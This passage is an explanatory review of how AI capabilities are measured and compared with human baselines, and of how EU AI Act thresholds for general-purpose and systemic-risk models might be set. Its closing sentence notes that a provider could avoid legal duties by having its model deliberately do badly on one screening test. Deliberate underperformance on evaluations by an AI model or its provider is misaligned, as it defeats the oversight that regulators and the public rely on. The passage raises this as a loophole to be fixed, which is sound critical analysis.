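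GPT-4o, which rated the demands of each item, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the most predictable. This could have been because it rated items as more demanding when it was itself likely to get them wrong, so the researchers repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. The predictions were almost as good (0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, which is good evidence that its own ratings were not the reason.

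The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were related to its failures on the same items. They report an average correlation of −0.06 and conclude that the two are mostly unrelated. But the individual correlations range from −0.35 to 0.38, so positive and negative values partly cancel out in the average. With 50 items per dimension, about one of the 18 correlations should fall beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five did. GPT-4o's ratings may therefore be less neutral on some dimensions than on others.

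Replacing one language model with another also cannot reveal a bias that both share. Prunty and colleagues, who used the same rating method in a study of workplace tasks, respond that the rater only applies a rubric containing human expertise. The rubric limits the bias but does not remove it, because the rater still has to estimate how much logic a question needs. A larger check by people outside the research team would be more convincing.

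### Whether level 6 is twice level 3

Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale based on how rarely people solve an item. Roughly, level $l$ means that it takes a group of $10^l$ people to be 95% sure that at least one of them can solve the item. If the ratings followed this rule, the scale would have equal steps and a natural zero. "Twice as demanding" would still have an unusual meaning, because doubling the level from 3 to 6 would raise the necessary group from a thousand people to a million. Only tests on human samples could show whether the ratings do follow the rule.

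The preprint gives another interpretation, in which doubling the level halves the log odds of success, but this doesn't fit the method's curves. The system with an ability of 3.85 would solve about 88% of items at level 2. Halving the log odds would give 73% at level 4, but the system solved 46%.

The successful predictions also do not support the ratio claim. A random forest only uses whether a demand is above or below some cut-off, so relabelling the levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 would leave its predictions unchanged.

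Much of the method still works without a ratio scale. Stretching one dimension's scale would usually leave the systems in the same order on that dimension. But it could change whether a system appears better at logic than at social reasoning, and it would change any average of the two scores. Prunty and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, claim less for their own scales. They do not assume that level 4 on one ability is equivalent to level 4 on another, or that any level corresponds to a fixed share of the population.

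### When half right is not enough

The system in the example, called E here, fails 29% of level-3 items even though its ability is 3.85. An auditor who needs 99% success therefore has to know how steeply the curve falls as well as the ability. Suppose another system, F, has the same ability as E but a curve about three times as steep.

| Demand level | System E succeeds | System F succeeds |
|---|---|---|
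| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 71% | 93% |
| 4 | 46% | 39% |

System F reaches 99% at about level 2.3. System E does not reach 99% even at level 0, although the two look identical on a chart of abilities.

The researchers justify the 50% threshold as the convention in psychometrics, and they warn that an ability of 4 means success on only half of the level-4 items. The curve is also steepest at 50%, which makes it a good point for comparing systems. For an auditor, though, the full curves are much more useful than the profile.

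Another option is to use the predictor for individual items and let the system handle only those with a predicted success rate of at least 99%. But an average calibration error of 1 to 4 percentage points is at least as large as the 1% failure rate the auditor is trying to guarantee.

The collection also contains too few easy items to show 99% success at the low levels where a system might achieve it. A system would need about 300 correct answers in a row for an auditor to be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 99%, but the curve for forming concepts and abstractions uses only one item at level 1 and 63 at level 2. Even with more items, a few errors in the answer key could make a perfect system appear to miss the target.

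### Judging which work suits AI

Researchers have since applied the approach to newer models, and some have proposed using it to classify models under the EU AI Act. Prunty and colleagues (2026) used it to judge which workplace tasks suit which systems. They wrote their own rubrics for 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rate about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks.

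The two raters hardly agreed on attention and inhibitory control, or on prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. They then merged the other 16 capabilities into eight, because difficult items tended to demand several at once and they could not separate these capabilities using the data.

The six profiled systems, from Google and OpenAI, all scored highest on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and lowest on planning and on reasoning about actions and objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level and a particularly large lead in planning.

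These profiles depend on one another more than ADeLe's do. In a trial with simulated systems, analysing each system separately recovered the shape of its profile but almost nothing about its overall level. The correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.12. Estimating one shared baseline for the whole group raised the correlation to 0.98. Because the baseline is shared, a system's estimated level can shift when the researchers add other systems to the analysis.

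To find out what work requires, the team surveyed 410 employees in six broad job areas. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, picked five capabilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is then a weighted average,

$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the logarithm of the system's capability $k$ and $w_k$ is that capability's share of the points.

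Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little. The researchers explain that nearly all the activities draw on the same core of knowledge, language and planning. An employer looking for the best of these six systems could have made the same choice from one overall score. The profiles made more difference to the order of the four weaker systems. For building rapport, the older and smaller GPT-4o mini rose to first among them.

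The study's main aim, however, is to find promising tasks for a given system, and the scale makes this less reliable. Suppose the rubric for social cognition is too lenient and raises every system's score on it by the same amount. The order of the systems for any one activity stays the same, because they all gain equally. But building rapport moves up relative to coding for every system, because social cognition has more weight in building rapport. Since the researchers don't assume that levels are equivalent across capabilities, their ranking of systems is more trustworthy than their ranking of tasks.

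The employees also rated how important each capability is to the work, rather than how much of it the work demands. Language is important for confirming a delivery date and for calming a furious customer, but the second task is much harder. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as comparisons, not as chances of success, and recommend using them to choose which tasks to pilot. They have not yet checked the scores against how well the systems do the work.

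## Human performance as the yardstick

An ability score of 3.85 means little to most readers, and a ranking of AI systems doesn't show how they compare with people, which is often what employers and governments want to know first.

A complete claim that a system has reached human level on a test includes three details: the group of people tested, the conditions under which they were tested, and the statistic of their scores, such as the median, that the system matched or exceeded. Those people's results are the *human baseline*. Changing any of these details can move a system from below human level to above it.

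### People, statistic and conditions

How a model compares with humans depends on which people it is compared with. A model that correctly answers half the questions in a university chemistry exam would outscore nearly every adult but score below nearly every chemist.

The choice of statistic is easier to overlook. Suppose ten people take each of two tests, and an AI system scores 75% on both.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
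|---|---|---|
| Human scores | Eight people at 80%, two at 30% | Eight people at 65%, two at 90% |
| Mean | 70% | 70% |
| Median | 80% | 65% |
| People the AI outperforms | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The AI scores five points above the human mean on both tests, but most people outscore it on the first. For the same reason, Burden and colleagues object to expressing an AI's score as a fraction of the human average. If everyone scores 50%, an AI that scores three-quarters of the average (37.5%) does worse than everyone. If people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average is still 50%, but the same AI outscores more than a third of people.

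Some human baselines measure a group's combined answers rather than individual performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), an early critique of "superhuman" claims about language tests, recommends that researchers state whether they averaged people's scores or took a majority vote. If three people each have an 80% chance of being right and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. An AI system that scores 85% would then be above the average person but below the majority vote.

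The conditions of human testing include the time allowed, the tools available and the pay. A worker paid a fixed fee per answer, for example, has a reason to hurry. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how viewing conditions affected people's accuracy on 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 outscored the first group and six outscored the second.

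Even the more generous condition may understate what people can do, because participants could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, while its creators had published a human score of 98.95%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the questions and answer formats differed, but a 38-point gap could easily reverse a judgment about whether a model performs at human level.

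Readers can rarely check the conditions under which people were tested. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced visual benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and only one stated a time limit. The original studies may still have been careful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would fix much of this underreporting by requiring developers to report the uncertainty of a human baseline and any important differences between the human test and the AI test, or to explain why they made no human comparison.

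### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a protocol in March 2026 that settles most of these choices in advance:

1. Evaluators test the system on a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties in the DeepMind taxonomy. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and stay private. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
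2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results form its *cognitive profile*.

Reporting the percentage of people an AI outperforms deals with the problem in the table above, where the AI would be at the 20th percentile on one test and the 80th on the other. Extreme percentages require a large sample to estimate, though, and the protocol doesn't specify a sample size. A system that outperforms 99% of the population has a 37% chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 100.

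Few people score above the median on all ten faculties, so this standard is more demanding than it sounds. If scores follow a normal distribution and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the figure for human cognitive tests, only about one person in eleven meets it. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only about one person in eleven on all ten. The DeepMind researchers describe a system above all ten medians as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean that the system matches half the people on all ten faculties at once.

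The rule about tools is hard to apply. The researchers want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. For a fair comparison, the people would need calculators too, but then neither side's score would be a good measure of mental arithmetic.

For now, the main obstacle is a lack of tests. The DeepMind researchers find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues added executive functions, which include planning, when they announced a $200,000 competition to fill the gaps. The organisers awarded prizes, and in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the one for executive functions. But the profiles in the original paper are of hypothetical systems, and as of early December 2026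 DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real system. Its newer benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has a different purpose. It uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

*AwarenessBench* (2026), which comes from outside DeepMind, may be the nearest thing to a measured profile. It compared language models with people who had at least a secondary education. Leading models matched people on many functions but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. Models' average scores across the functions spanned 45.27 points, compared with 9.44 for different groups of people. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because group averages hide the differences between individual people, while each model is scored separately.

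### The score in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a description of a "well-educated adult" rather than with a measured sample of people. This adult would score 100%, with each of ten domains contributing up to 10 points. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
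| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 come from tasks with images or sound, on which GPT-4 scored nothing because it could not process either. The gap therefore reflects both better thinking and new kinds of input and output.

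Because the domains have equal weights, a high total can hide a complete failure in one of them. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would forget each conversation by the start of the next. The researchers give this example and compare the condition to amnesia. They call their weights one of many reasonable choices and recommend publishing the domain scores along with the total. Multiplying the domain scores would expose the failure, but it would also give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems a worse summary than 57%.

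It is also unclear how people would score. The researchers explain that 100% means mastering everything tested, not having a college degree. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose up to two points, and one who can't tell which of two notes is higher would lose another point. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, a score of 57% shows only how much of a checklist was met, and nobody knows whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%.

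The checklist has practical advantages. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can switch to better tests as they appear, and anyone can grade by hand. The researchers accept that graders' totals may differ.

### One person in 100,000

Burden and colleagues propose to attach human success rates to the demand levels of ADeLe, the method that rates how much of each ability a test item requires. After this calibration, which psychologists call *norming*, about one person in $10^l$ would be able to solve an item at level $l$, so about one in a thousand could solve a level-3 item. Readers could then interpret a model's ability score by how many people can solve items at the same level.

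Human performance at the lower levels is affordable to measure. The researchers suggest recruiting people online and collecting dozens of answers to each of a few hundred items per domain. This is optimistic for a single level-2 item, since 50 people would produce no correct answer about 60% of the time. Pooling items helps, because 100 such items with 50 answers each should yield about 50 correct answers.

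The plan fails at level 5 because evaluators would need to test about 100,000 people to expect one success on an item, and even then they would have a 37% chance of seeing none. They would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Multiple-choice items make rare knowledge even harder to detect. If 100,000 people guess at a question with four options, about 25,000 will be right. That number will typically vary by more than 100 from one sample to the next, so nobody could tell if one person actually knew the answer.

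Burden and colleagues offer some ways around the problem. One is to test people on items of medium difficulty, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the hard items. This is cheap, but it assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose the success rate falls tenfold per level up to level 2 but only fivefold per level after that. One person in 12,500 could then solve the items labelled "one in 100,000", and testing enough people to detect the error would be too expensive.

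A language model could instead pick out the hardest items, so that human experts need to attempt only those. But the model's difficulty ratings may differ from people's. *RIDE* (2025) reports such a mismatch between the difficulty levels humans assigned to 2,000 mathematics questions and the error rates of 35 models on them.

Evaluators could also recruit specialists. If one adult in 1,000 is a specialist and one specialist in 100 solves the item, the rate for all adults is one in 100,000, and a few hundred specialists are enough to estimate it. But this works only if the evaluators know how common specialists are and nobody else can solve the item. Otherwise, as Burden and colleagues acknowledge, the result confirms only that at least one person can solve it.

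These remedies still require choosing a population. An item that one adult in 1,000 can solve is at level 3 for adults, but it is at level 1 for chemists if one chemist in ten can solve it. Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants for education and expertise, recording their backgrounds, and using shared items to connect samples from different populations. These steps make the levels reproducible, but a regulator must still decide whether to compare a model with chemists or with everyone.

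### Whether the test measures the same ability in a machine

Even a perfect human baseline leaves an objection standing. A test that measures memory in people may measure something else in a language model. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group that takes it. For a person and a machine with the same ability $\theta$, it requires that

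$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{person}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{machine})$$

for every item. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists check this condition thoroughly before moving a test from one human group to another, and that a move to language models needs the same check. Applied to abilities, the argument runs as follows:

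1. Test answers are evidence of an ability only if there is a known relationship between the two.
2. Psychologists established that relationship by studying people.
3. A machine can reach the same answers by a different route, so the relationship may not hold for it.
4. Until someone checks, equal scores do not show that a person and a machine have equal ability.

Digit span is a classic memory test in which an examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats them in the same order or in reverse. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models a written version of the test and compared the results with published human data.

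| Share of lists correct | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, same order | 33% | 75% |
| Three digits, reversed | 96% | 61% |

A person who can repeat nine digits can almost certainly reverse three, so no single level of human working memory would explain the models' scores on both tasks. The digits stay in the model's input while it answers, so repeating them probably only requires copying. The gap between forward and backward scores was smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters and may be smaller still in leading systems, but copying would not measure memory even if a model scored perfectly.

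The same thing happened when the models had to learn a list of 16 words over several rounds. They recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, but did not improve after that, whereas people gained about 1.5 words per round. The words were visible throughout, so the models had little to learn.

For metacognition, the comparison depends on how the evaluator measures the model's confidence. Hou and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with each answer and measured discrimination, which is how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. The researchers then tested the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the possible answers. In the 41 models where this worked well enough, the probabilities scored 0.76, slightly better than people. DeepMind's rule of using the same response format for people and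 models would favour the stated ratings, since people have no internal probabilities to read. An engineer who wanted to know whether the model contains a usable signal that an answer may be wrong would prefer the probabilities.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether human groupings of tasks, such as working memory or cognitive control, help predict the scores of unfamiliar models. The human grouping gave no reliable advantage, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. In simulations with groupings about as strong as those in one human dataset, the human grouping nearly always stood out from the random ones, so the test was probably sensitive enough to detect a pattern of that size. This is moderately strong evidence against invariance for these tasks, but the researchers tested no closed models. No people took the text versions either, so rewriting the tasks as text could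 explain some of the differences. The results also don't show that models lack these abilities.

Other tests provide similar evidence. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 reach human-level accuracy, but often by using shortcut rules that the test designers did not intend. The mismatch in *RIDE* is also relevant, because invariance requires each item to be equally hard for people and machines of equal ability. It is weaker evidence, since the human data are difficulty ratings rather than people's results. However, ADeLe's demand levels, which describe difficulty for people, also mostly track difficulty for models.

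Defenders of ability scores can answer that a score is useful if it predicts what a system will do on new tasks, whether or not the system resembles a person. Burden and colleagues take this view when they say that successful predictions validate the use of ability scores. They put the discrimination of ADeLe's predictions at 0.85 or higher, which is above the averages in the original study.

Prediction is a useful standard because a test can fail to meet it. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. The questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result does not carry over to ability tests, but it shows that a human test can produce orderly scores for a machine without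 predicting anything useful.

For forecasting a system's own performance, this reply seems right. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a system has better memory than 80% of people. Readers will take that claim to cover memory tasks outside the test. For people, that inference is usually safe because performance on one memory task helps predict performance on others. The digit-span results show how the inference can fail for a machine, since a model could rank near the top of the human sample for repeating digits and near the bottom for reversing them.

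In DeepMind's protocol, the same people would do several tasks for each faculty. Evaluators could therefore test such claims by leaving one task out, calculating the system's percentile from the rest, and checking whether the system outperforms about the same share of people on the missing task.

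## Thresholds that decide a model's legal status

Ability scores can change by small amounts, but a legal duty either applies to a model or it doesn't. The EU AI Act sets two thresholds. The lower one separates general-purpose AI models from all other models, and the upper one identifies those with *systemic risk*, whose providers have extra duties. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), these providers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect the models against theft and misuse.

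### What the law asks about capability

Under the official definitions in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. Capabilities are high-impact if they are at least as strong as those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Competence doesn't depend on how good other models are, so a model above the lower line this year should still be above it in ten years. But high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the current leaders, so a model can lose them just because better models have appeared. The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best model does, the second-best has no high-impact capabilities. The plural wording suggests a leading group, but then somebody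 has to decide which models belong to it.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Evaluators establish high-impact capabilities with technical tools, including "indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

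When deciding whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other capability evaluations, and the number of users (listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* and on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

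A model trained with little computation can therefore qualify on its capabilities, but Article 51 sets no score that it must reach. The article directs the Commission to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 lists none. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had no capability threshold, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that month, left Article 51 unchanged.

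The European Commission has said it may change the computation threshold or add others. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Enforcement has gone ahead in the meantime, with the Commission's AI Office sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

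The lower line also has a computation figure. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use $10^{23}$ operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, just over the lower line. It would take about 100 times as much to cross the upper one.

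*AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but both numerical thresholds now in use measure computation. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre consulted 15 outside experts on how to fill in what the law leaves unspecified. Two of the resulting studies, neither of which is official policy, propose capability tests, one for each threshold.

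### Four abilities for the lower line

Burden and colleagues take on the definition of a general-purpose model. Of the 14 abilities on Tolan and colleagues' list, they keep four:

- attention and search, or focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
- comprehension and compositional expression, or understanding and producing language and other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions
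- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out ten capabilities, including planning, perception and metacognition. Their general reasons are that a model can be general-purpose without mastering everything and that a shorter list is less work for developers. Their example is sensorimotor interaction, which a robot needs but many demanding intellectual tasks do not. They treat sight and hearing mainly as channels for information, so a model that reasons well in speech gets credit for reasoning even if it cannot read. They also call other selections defensible.

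That reasoning is weakest for planning, since many tasks people give general-purpose models involve several steps that depend on each other. Burden and colleagues answer that benchmarks already check whether a model completes its tasks. But ADeLe, the test battery they recommend, has no planning scale, so a planning failure would either lower some other score or go unnoticed. ADeLe already has scales for metacognition, so that would have been easy to include.

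An evaluator first decides what to test, including any tools such as web search, because the law classifies models but tools change what a model can do. At this stage, the evaluator also excludes models that cannot follow instructions for varied tasks. The evaluator then runs the ADeLe battery on the remaining models, gives each model an ability score in each domain, and combines its scores into one measure of generality.

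### What a cut at 4.0 would include

Burden and colleagues illustrate the method with the ADeLe scores of 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They combine the domain scores using the usual *arithmetic mean*, the *geometric mean* (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores) and the *harmonic mean* ($n$ divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals). A low score in one domain lowers the geometric and harmonic means more than the arithmetic mean. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

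| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

The choice of average hardly matters for these models. The researchers moved the threshold from 1 to 5 in steps of a quarter of a level, and by their published means, each of the 15 models falls on the same side of the threshold at every step, whichever of the three averages is used. They suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

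However, all 15 are language models with fairly even profiles. The difficult legal cases will be models with uneven profiles, such as one that proves theorems but can barely summarise a letter. The sample included no such model, so the agreement between the averages is weak evidence of how they would rate one.

The position of the cut matters much more:

| Cut (arithmetic mean) | Models at or above it | Models lost since the previous row |
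|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | |
| 3.75 | 5 | Llama-3.2-90B, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek distilled 7B |
| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek distilled 14B |
| 4.5 | 1 | DeepSeek distilled 32B, OpenAI o1-mini |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 fits the legal idea of competence and captures models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is below 4.0 on all three averages in their table, so the definition would exclude what was then one of the world's most widely used models. The shortfall is small, since on a curve like system E's in the earlier ADeLe example, a tenth of a level is the difference between solving 47% and 50% of level-4 items.

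A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek *distilled* from its larger R1 model, by training it on R1's outputs, passes the same threshold. This is probably partly because none of the four domains is knowledge, which depended mostly on a model's size in Zhou and colleagues' results. Leaving knowledge out favours small models that reason well. Someone who wants a model for law, medicine and travel advice might reasonably find GPT-4o more general than the distilled model, although one can argue that a model can look facts up and that reasoning is the more general ability.

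A threshold of 4.0 also fits badly with the rest of the Act. Burden and colleagues quote Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters that were trained at large scale should count as general-purpose. Llama-3.1-405B has about 400 times that many parameters but would fall below the threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, would fall 1.7 levels short.

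The threshold also fits poorly with the researchers' proposal to norm the scale so that about one person in 10,000 can solve a level-4 item. A model at 4.0 would then solve half of those items, which is far more than "competently" suggests. Either the current levels are far from that norm, or the threshold is much too high.

Burden and colleagues leave the final figure to the authorities and recommend that they publish their reasons for it. They also want the figure recalibrated as models improve. Recalibration would suit the upper threshold better than the lower one, because a model doesn't become less competent when other models improve.

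### Averaging abilities or counting them

The alternative to an average is a pass mark for each domain. Burden and colleagues suggest that a model might qualify by passing three of the four, which allows for one blind spot. Suppose the pass mark is 4.0 and two models have these scores:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Arithmetic mean | Domains passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
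| Model G | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.70 | 2 |
| Model H | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.45 | 3 |

Model G qualifies by its average and model H by the count. Counting seems closer to the words "wide range", because a very high score in one domain can't make up for failure in several others. But the count doesn't reflect how far a score is from the pass mark, and here it excludes G, which has no real weakness, and admits H, which has a serious one. The harmonic mean, which is 4.6 for G and 2.9 for H, gives more weight to weak domains without treating 3.9 as a failure.

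The count also depends on how evaluators divide the domains. In their experiment, Burden and colleagues counted six scores rather than four, because they split language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. A model that is weak in language then fails two parts out of six instead of one out of four. They found that changing the required number of passes by one could change the status of several models with similar abilities.

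### One score from four benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, rank models on a single scale and set the upper line at the score of a chosen model. They build the scale with *principal component analysis*. With two benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, each model can be plotted as a point with one score on each axis. If models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, the points form a long diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line summarises both scores. The method works the same way with four benchmarks, except that the plot has four dimensions.

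The researchers tested 33 models on MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (expert science questions), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They subtracted each benchmark's mean and divided by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate. They then found the first component. A model's score is

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i c_i \, \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

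where $x_i$ is its result on benchmark $i$, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and spread for that benchmark, and $c_i$ is the benchmark's weight in the component. With the numbers filled in, this becomes

$$2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

GPT-4o's results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or about 0.98. The published score is 0.993 because the researchers calculated it with unrounded weights. They use the published score as their example threshold and suggest that providers put their own results into the formula, but with the rounded weights GPT-4o would fall below that threshold.

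A point on GPQA-diamond counts the most because the models' scores on it are closest together, not because science is more important. Once the formula accounts for the spread of scores, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, at 23 to 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version in which the authority averages the four percentages or weights them by what it considers important. This version seems better for a legal test because providers and courts could check it by hand.

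The first component explains 69% of the variance in the scores, so it misses nearly a third of the variation between models. Some of that remaining variation is probably due to errors. In the study's data, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The researchers call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. Such failures also affect the other models' results, because the means, spreads and weights come from all 33 models' scores.

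The full proposal has six benchmarks. The other two, reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can repair software and do machine-learning work as an agent. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are well known, general and public, and that require no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Public questions let providers test their own models but make leaks more likely, so the researchers also allow hidden test sets.

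### Choosing the reference model

The analysis puts models in order but cannot determine which of them are "the most advanced". For that, the authority picks a *reference model* that it considers to be on the border, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. The choice has a large effect:

| Reference model | Models at or above its score, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 |
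| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 |
| o1-preview | 2 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose GPT-4o as the reference model for early 2025. By July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Naming a reference model lets officials and companies debate a product they know instead of an abstract number. It also makes the policy choice explicit, whereas a formula might hide it.

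Different experts wrote the two proposals for different purposes, and the resulting thresholds can conflict. Under the Act, every model with systemic risk is a general-purpose model. But if the authorities set the threshold for general-purpose models at 4.0 and used GPT-4o as the reference for high-impact capabilities, GPT-4o would have high-impact capabilities without being general-purpose. Whoever sets one threshold needs to check it against the other.

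To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and nobody assumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Those that are left take the other benchmarks and receive an overall score.

In the researchers' data, none of the nine models that scored at or above GPT-4o would have been excluded early. The second stage's wording is unclear about whether one low score is enough to exclude a model or both scores must be low. Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 35.9% in science and 45.2% in mathematics, would be excluded only if one low score is enough.

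The stages and the formula would also treat uneven models differently. A hypothetical small reasoning model might score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 90% in mathematics and 95% in programming. Its overall score would be 2.33, higher than all but three of the 33 models, but the first stage would exclude it. A provider could also avoid the duties by having its model do badly on only one test.

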